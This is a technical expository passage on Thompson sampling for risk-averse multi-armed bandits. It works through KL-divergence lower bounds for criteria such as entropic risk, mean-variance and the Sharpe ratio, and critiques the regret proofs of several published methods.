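Suppose two arms give rewards of 0 or 1, and after ten pulls of each their averages are 0.6 and 0.5. If the learner initially considered every success probability equally likely, the second arm's candidate beats the first's about one time in three. With the same averages after 100 pulls of each, this happens 8% of the time, and after 1,000 pulls of each, about three times in a million. The learner therefore explores less as evidence accumulates. Using a risk criterion changes only the scoring step.

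### How many pulls no policy can avoid

The minimum number of pulls depends on how easily the worse arm could be mistaken for one at least as good as the best. The Kullback–Leibler divergence in Lai and Robbins's bound is, for two distributions $F$ and $G$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(F,G)=\mathbb{E}_F\left[\log\frac{f(X)}{g(X)}\right],$$

where $f$ and $g$ are the two densities, or the two sets of probabilities. It is zero if $F$ and $G$ are the same, and infinite if $F$ can produce rewards that are impossible under $G$. The quantity that matters for a criterion $U$ is the smallest divergence from the arm to any distribution that scores at least $c$,

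$$\mathcal{K}_{\inf}(F,c)=\inf\{\mathrm{KL}(F,G):\ U(G)\ge c\},$$

where $G$ ranges over all the distributions that the learner considers possible.

Chang and Tan (2021), in *A Unifying Theory of Thompson Sampling for Continuous Risk-Averse Bandits*, prove that for large $T$ a good policy must pull each worse arm at least about

$$\frac{\log T}{\mathcal{K}_{\inf}(F_i,\,U(F_*))}$$

times. As in Lai and Robbins's bound, a good policy is one that does well on every problem, and the argument is the same. For each distribution $G$ that would make arm $i$ the best, the learner needs about $\log T/\mathrm{KL}(F_i,G)$ pulls to rule it out, and the nearest $G$ takes the most. Cowan and Katehakis (2015), in *Sequential Experimentation Under Generalized Ranking*, had already proved a lower bound of this kind for a general score, and gave conditions under which an upper confidence bound policy achieves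 it.

For normal arms, the divergence from mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ to mean $m$ and variance $v$ is

$$\frac12\left[\log\frac{v}{\sigma^2}+\frac{\sigma^2+(m-\mu)^2}{v}-1\right].$$

Under entropic risk with $\theta=1$, an arm with normal rewards scores its mean minus half its variance. For example, a worse arm with mean 1 and variance 0.25 scores 0.875, and a best arm with mean 1.4 and variance 0.85 scores 0.975. The normal distribution nearest to the worse arm's that scores 0.975 has mean 1.093 and variance 0.237, at a divergence of 0.0192. The learner must therefore pull the worse arm about $52\log T$ times, or 720 times in a million rounds. The best arm's own distribution is at a divergence of 0.353, so $2.8\log T$ pulls would be enough to rule out that the two arms are identical, and the rest are needed to rule out closer distributions that would also score at least 0.975.

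The lowest possible regret also depends on which distributions the learner considers possible. Suppose the goal is to maximize the mean and the learner assumes nothing about the tails. Mixing in a reward of $1/\delta^2$ with probability $\delta$ raises the mean by about $1/\delta$, but the divergence from the original distribution to the new one is only $-\log(1-\delta)$. As $\delta$ shrinks, the mean grows without limit while the divergence goes to zero, so $\mathcal{K}_{\inf}$ is zero and logarithmic regret is impossible. Semi-variance and entropic risk don't have this problem, because a huge but rare gain hardly improves them.

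Multiplying the minimum number of pulls of arm $i$ by its gap $\Delta_i$ gives a lower bound on the regret from that arm, so the bound doesn't require quasiconvexity or include the cost of switching between arms.

### When one linear condition is enough

The transformed reward $Y$ is $-\max(r-X,0)^2$ for semi-variance and $-e^{-\theta X}$ for entropic risk. A distribution $G$ is good enough, meaning at least as good as the best arm, if $\mathbb{E}_G[Y]\ge c$, where $c$ is now the best arm's mean transformed reward. This condition involves a single expectation, so it is linear in $G$. Since the divergence is convex in $G$, finding the nearest good enough distribution is a convex problem.

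If the learner allows every distribution whose transformed reward is at most $y_{\max}$, and $c$ is below $y_{\max}$, the problem reduces to a search for one number:

$$\mathcal{K}_{\inf}(F,c)=\max_{0\le\lambda\le 1/(y_{\max}-c)}\mathbb{E}_F\bigl[\log\bigl(1-\lambda(Y-c)\bigr)\bigr].$$

To see why the right side can't be too large, write $Z=1-\lambda(Y-c)$. It is never negative, and its average under any good enough $G$ is at most 1. Since the logarithm is concave,

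$$\mathbb{E}_F[\log Z]-\mathrm{KL}(F,G)=\mathbb{E}_F\left[\log\frac{Z\,g(X)}{f(X)}\right]\le\log\mathbb{E}_G[Z]\le 0.$$

Every $\lambda$ therefore gives a number no larger than the divergence, and the best $\lambda$ gives $\mathcal{K}_{\inf}$ itself.

For arm C and a best arm that has the same shortfall half as often, the formula gives 0.0207, which explains why KL-UCB pulls arm C about 670 times in a million rounds. If the best arm never falls short, $\mathcal{K}_{\inf}$ is infinite, because a single shortfall proves that an arm is worse.

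For entropic risk, the formula also shows what a learner gains by knowing that rewards are normal. When the gap $\Delta$ is very small, the minimum number of pulls is about $2V\log T/\Delta^2$, with

$$V_{\text{normal}}=\sigma^2+\frac{\theta^2\sigma^4}{2},\qquad V_{\text{any}}=\frac{e^{\theta^2\sigma^2}-1}{\theta^2}=\sigma^2+\frac{\theta^2\sigma^4}{2}+\frac{\theta^4\sigma^6}{6}+\cdots$$

The arms are normal in both cases, but the learner knows this only in the first. The first two terms of the series are the same, so knowing it reduces the number of pulls by only 1% when $\theta\sigma=0.5$. Without knowing it, the learner needs 4.5 times as many pulls at $\theta\sigma=2$ and about 160 times as many at $\theta\sigma=3$.

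### Variance and the ratios need a wider search

Variance isn't the expectation of a fixed function, but it is the smallest of many such expectations:

$$\sigma^2=\min_m\mathbb{E}[(X-m)^2],$$

with the minimum at $m=\mu$. A distribution therefore has a mean-variance of at least $c$ exactly when some number $m$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_G\bigl[X-\rho(X-m)^2\bigr]\ge c.$$

For each fixed $m$ this is a linear condition, so the formula with $\lambda$ applies. The good enough distributions are the union of these linear sets over all $m$, so the learner computes the smallest divergence for each $m$ and takes the lowest result. For rewards between 0 and 1, the learner only needs to check values of $m$ between 0 and 1.

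A union of convex sets usually isn't convex. Two distributions can each be good enough for different values of $m$ while their mixture isn't good enough for any value. The same property makes mixing arms unhelpful under mean-variance, and here it makes $\mathcal{K}_{\inf}$ harder to compute.

Suppose, for example, that the objective is negative variance and two arms each pay 0 or 1. The best arm pays 1 with probability 0.9, and the other does so with probability 0.3. An arm is at least as good as the best if its success probability is at least 0.9 ($m=0.9$) or at most 0.1 ($m=0.1$). The divergences from the worse arm to these two limits are 1.03 and 0.154. The smaller one determines that the learner needs $6.5\log T$ pulls of the worse arm. Considering only success probabilities of at least 0.9 would give $0.97\log T$.

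Zhu and Tan accounted for both possibilities in their Thompson sampling method for such arms. When the criterion gives the mean almost no weight, their bound for this example is about $12.5\log T$ pulls. Chang and Tan replaced this bound with the exact minimum.

The Sharpe ratio needs a second search because of its square root. For any $v>0$,

$$\sqrt v=\min_{a>0}\frac12\left(a+\frac va\right).$$

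If the best arm's ratio $c$ is positive, another distribution is at least as good exactly when some $m$ and some $a>0$ satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_G\left[X-r-\frac c2\left(a+\frac{\varepsilon+(X-m)^2}{a}\right)\right]\ge0.$$

This is again linear in $G$ once $m$ and $a$ are fixed. For the Sortino ratio, $\max(r-X,0)^2$ replaces $(X-m)^2$, so the search is only over $a$.

When every arm's mean is below the target, $c$ is negative and the inequality must hold for every $m$ and $a$ instead of for one pair. The good-enough distributions then form an intersection of linear sets, which is convex. This makes the nearest such distribution easier to find, but alternating between arms can now improve the ratio.

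### Thompson sampling for normal rewards

If the learner knows that rewards are normal, a mean and a variance fully describe a candidate distribution. Zhu and Tan's Mean-Variance Thompson Sampling (MVTS) draws both as SRTS, the Sharpe ratio method, does, and pulls the arm whose candidate has the highest mean-variance. Zhu and Tan also tried two simpler versions that draw only the mean or only the variance. In simulations, each did best when the quantity it drew dominated the criterion, and MVTS came close to the better of the two in both cases.

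For arms with variances of at most 1, their theorem gives the same limit on pulls as the SRTS theorem: the larger of $2\log T/(\mu_1-\mu_i)^2$ and $\log T/h(\sigma_i^2/\sigma_1^2)$, where arm 1 is the best and $h(x)=(x-1-\log x)/2$. In the normal example above, this limit is $12.5\log T$, well below the $52\log T$ that every good policy needs, so the theorem can't hold for all normal arms. The proof has the same flaw as the SRTS proof, which matters in this example because the best arm has the higher variance.

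Ang and colleagues avoid this flaw in their method for entropic risk, ERTS, which draws candidates in the same way and scores them by entropic risk. They point out that a worse arm can overtake the best only if its drawn mean is too high by a share $\xi$ of the gap, or its drawn variance is low enough to make up the rest. Their limit on pulls is

$$\max\left\{\frac{2}{\xi^2\Delta_i^2},\ \frac{1}{h\!\left(\dfrac{\theta\sigma_i^2}{\theta\sigma_i^2-2(1-\xi)\Delta_i}\right)}\right\}\log T$$

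for any $\xi$ between 0 and 1 that keeps the denominator inside $h$ positive. In the example, the best choice is $\xi\approx0.86$, which gives about $271\log T$.

The paper describes this as the lowest possible number of pulls, but it is more than five times the true minimum of $52\log T$. To show that the limit is tight, the paper considers a hypothetical normal arm with the same variance as the worse arm and a slightly higher mean. In the example, the mean is raised by only 0.043, but it would have to be raised by 0.1 to match the best arm.

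Most of the excess comes from drawing the mean with variance $1/s$ after $s$ pulls, when the average's actual variance is $0.25/s$. This alone multiplies the number of pulls by about four. Ang and colleagues also allow variances above 1. In that case, an unlucky start can make the learner abandon the best arm, as it can with SRTS.

### Random weights on past rewards

Chang and Tan do not assume a particular shape for the reward distributions. Their first method, ρ-MTS, applies when the possible rewards form a known finite list, such as 0, ½ and 1. (The ρ stands for any criterion, not the weight on variance.) The learner starts with one imaginary observation of each value and adds the real ones as they arrive. To draw a candidate, it draws probabilities for the values from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces sets of positive numbers that add up to 1. On average these probabilities match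 each value's share of the observations, and they vary less as the counts grow.

After $n$ pulls of a worse arm, the chance that its candidate is as good as the best arm is roughly $e^{-n\mathcal{K}_{\inf}}$. When $n$ reaches $\log T/\mathcal{K}_{\inf}$, this chance is about $1/T$, so such a candidate turns up about once in the remaining rounds. This is how Thompson sampling can achieve the lower bound.

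The proof must also show that the best arm recovers from a bad start. For this, Chang and Tan require the criterion to be dominant, which is a condition on the nearest good enough distribution. In the form their theorem uses, there must be one reward whose probability can rise, while all other probabilities fall or stay the same, without ever lowering the score. They show that CVaR and many other distortion riskmetrics satisfy this condition, because moving probability to the highest reward never lowers the score.

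The same argument works for every monotone criterion, so the theorem covers semi-variance and entropic risk, and also mean-variance when rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\rho$ is at most one half. Chang and Tan claim the result for these three criteria only when arms have two possible rewards.

Their second method, ρ-NPTS, doesn't need a list of possible rewards. For rewards between 0 and 1, it works as follows.

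1. Start each arm's record with one imaginary reward of 1, called the anchor.
2. In every round, give the rewards in each record random weights that add up to 1, with every set of weights equally likely.
3. Compute the criterion on each reweighted record.
4. Pull the arm with the highest score and add the new reward to its record.

Suppose an arm has given rewards of 0.8, 0.8 and 0, so its record with the anchor is 1, 0.8, 0.8, 0. Weights of 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 give a mean of 0.66 and a variance of 0.112, so the mean-variance at $\rho=1$ is 0.55. In another round the weights might be 0.3, 0.3, 0.35 and 0.05, which raise the mean-variance to 0.78. The algorithm can use a different criterion by computing it on the same reweighted record, with no other changes.

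Chang and Tan tested ρ-NPTS on three arms with a criterion that added mean-variance to CVaR. Over 5,000 rounds and 50 runs, its regret stayed close to the lower bound. They had no proof of this because their inequality for random weights contains a factor of about $n^{M/2}$ when there are $M+1$ possible rewards. If the list of possible rewards is fixed, $e^{-n\mathcal{K}_{\inf}}$ soon shrinks faster than this factor grows. But ρ-NPTS gives every past reward its own weight, so $M$ grows with $n$ and the factor becomes about $n^{n/2}$, which grows faster than any exponential.

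### Grouping rewards on a grid

*Asymptotic Optimality of Thompson Sampling for Risk-Averse Bandits with Sub-Gaussian Rewards* (Chang, June 2026) controls this factor in its proof by dividing the range from 0 to 1 into $M$ equal bins and moving every reward in a record to the upper end of its bin. The total weights of the occupied bins again follow a Dirichlet distribution, but there are at most $M$ such bins, however long the record is. The factor is then at most about $n^{(M-1)/2}$, which the exponential outweighs. Moving each reward by at most $1/M$ changes a continuous criterion only slightly, and using more bins makes the change as small as necessary. The learner itself does not use the bins.

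The theorem states that the regret of ρ-NPTS matches the lower bound, including the constant in front of $\log T$, if one arm is best and the criterion is continuous. Dominance is no longer necessary, and the learner doesn't need a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the score can change, which many confidence-bound methods use to set the bonus. Tan and colleagues give an example of a criterion without a Lipschitz constant. It assigns a score of $\sqrt p$ to an arm whose reward is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, so when $p$ is close to zero, a tiny change in $p$ changes the score disproportionately.

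Each arm's rewards must also have a density no higher than some constant $B$. Each bin then has probability at most $B/M$, so the grid barely changes the distribution. The density requirement excludes Bernoulli arms, whose rewards are only 0 or 1, and any other arm that gives a particular reward with positive probability. ρ-MTS covers many of these cases.

Two of the conditions need tightening. The theorem requires only that small changes in the distribution function have little effect on the score, but continuity has to mean that small changes in the rewards also have little effect. The six criteria satisfy this stronger condition for rewards between 0 and 1, provided the ratios include a positive $\varepsilon$. Chang argues that the Sharpe ratio doesn't need $\varepsilon$, because a density of at most $B$ makes the variance at least $1/(32B^2)$. That bound holds for the arms but not for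 a reweighted record, which can put nearly all its weight on one reward and have almost no variance.

The anchor must also make an untried arm look attractive. It does for all six criteria when the target is at most 1, because a certain reward of 1 then gets the highest possible score. If the goal is to maximise variance, the anchor makes an untried arm look unattractive. Both arms start with a score of zero, and after the first pull one of them always has a positive score, so the learner never tries the other.

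Chang's extension to unbounded rewards, including normal ones, assumes sub-Gaussian tails and a bounded density. There is no highest possible reward to add to each arm's record, so the learner starts by pulling each arm once. Take entropic risk with $\theta=1$ and two normal arms with means 1 and 0 and variance 1, which score 0.5 and −0.5. There is a 2% chance that the better arm's first reward is below −1. With only one reward in the record, every reweighting gives that same reward as the arm's score. The other arm's scores may stay higher forever, in which case the learner never pulls the better arm again. Expected regret then grows in proportion to $T$, contrary to the theorem. Starting with a large enough multiple of $\log T$ pulls of each arm should restore logarithmic regret, but with the extra pulls the regret would no longer match the exact constant.

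The simulations don't show this trap. With the Sharpe ratio as the criterion and two normal arms with means 1.5 and 1 and variance 1, regret followed the lower bound closely over 10,000 rounds and 200 runs. If the learner had started with one pull of each arm and used no $\varepsilon$, about 6% of the runs should have been stuck with the worse arm, because an arm whose only reward is negative has a ratio of minus infinity. The simulated version therefore probably differed from the published description.

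Reweighting is also slow because the learner needs a new weight for every past reward in every round, or about 500 billion weights over a million rounds. Chang suggests keeping only a random sample of each arm's rewards, up to a fixed size. This limits the work per round, but whether the method would still achieve the lowest possible regret is an open question.
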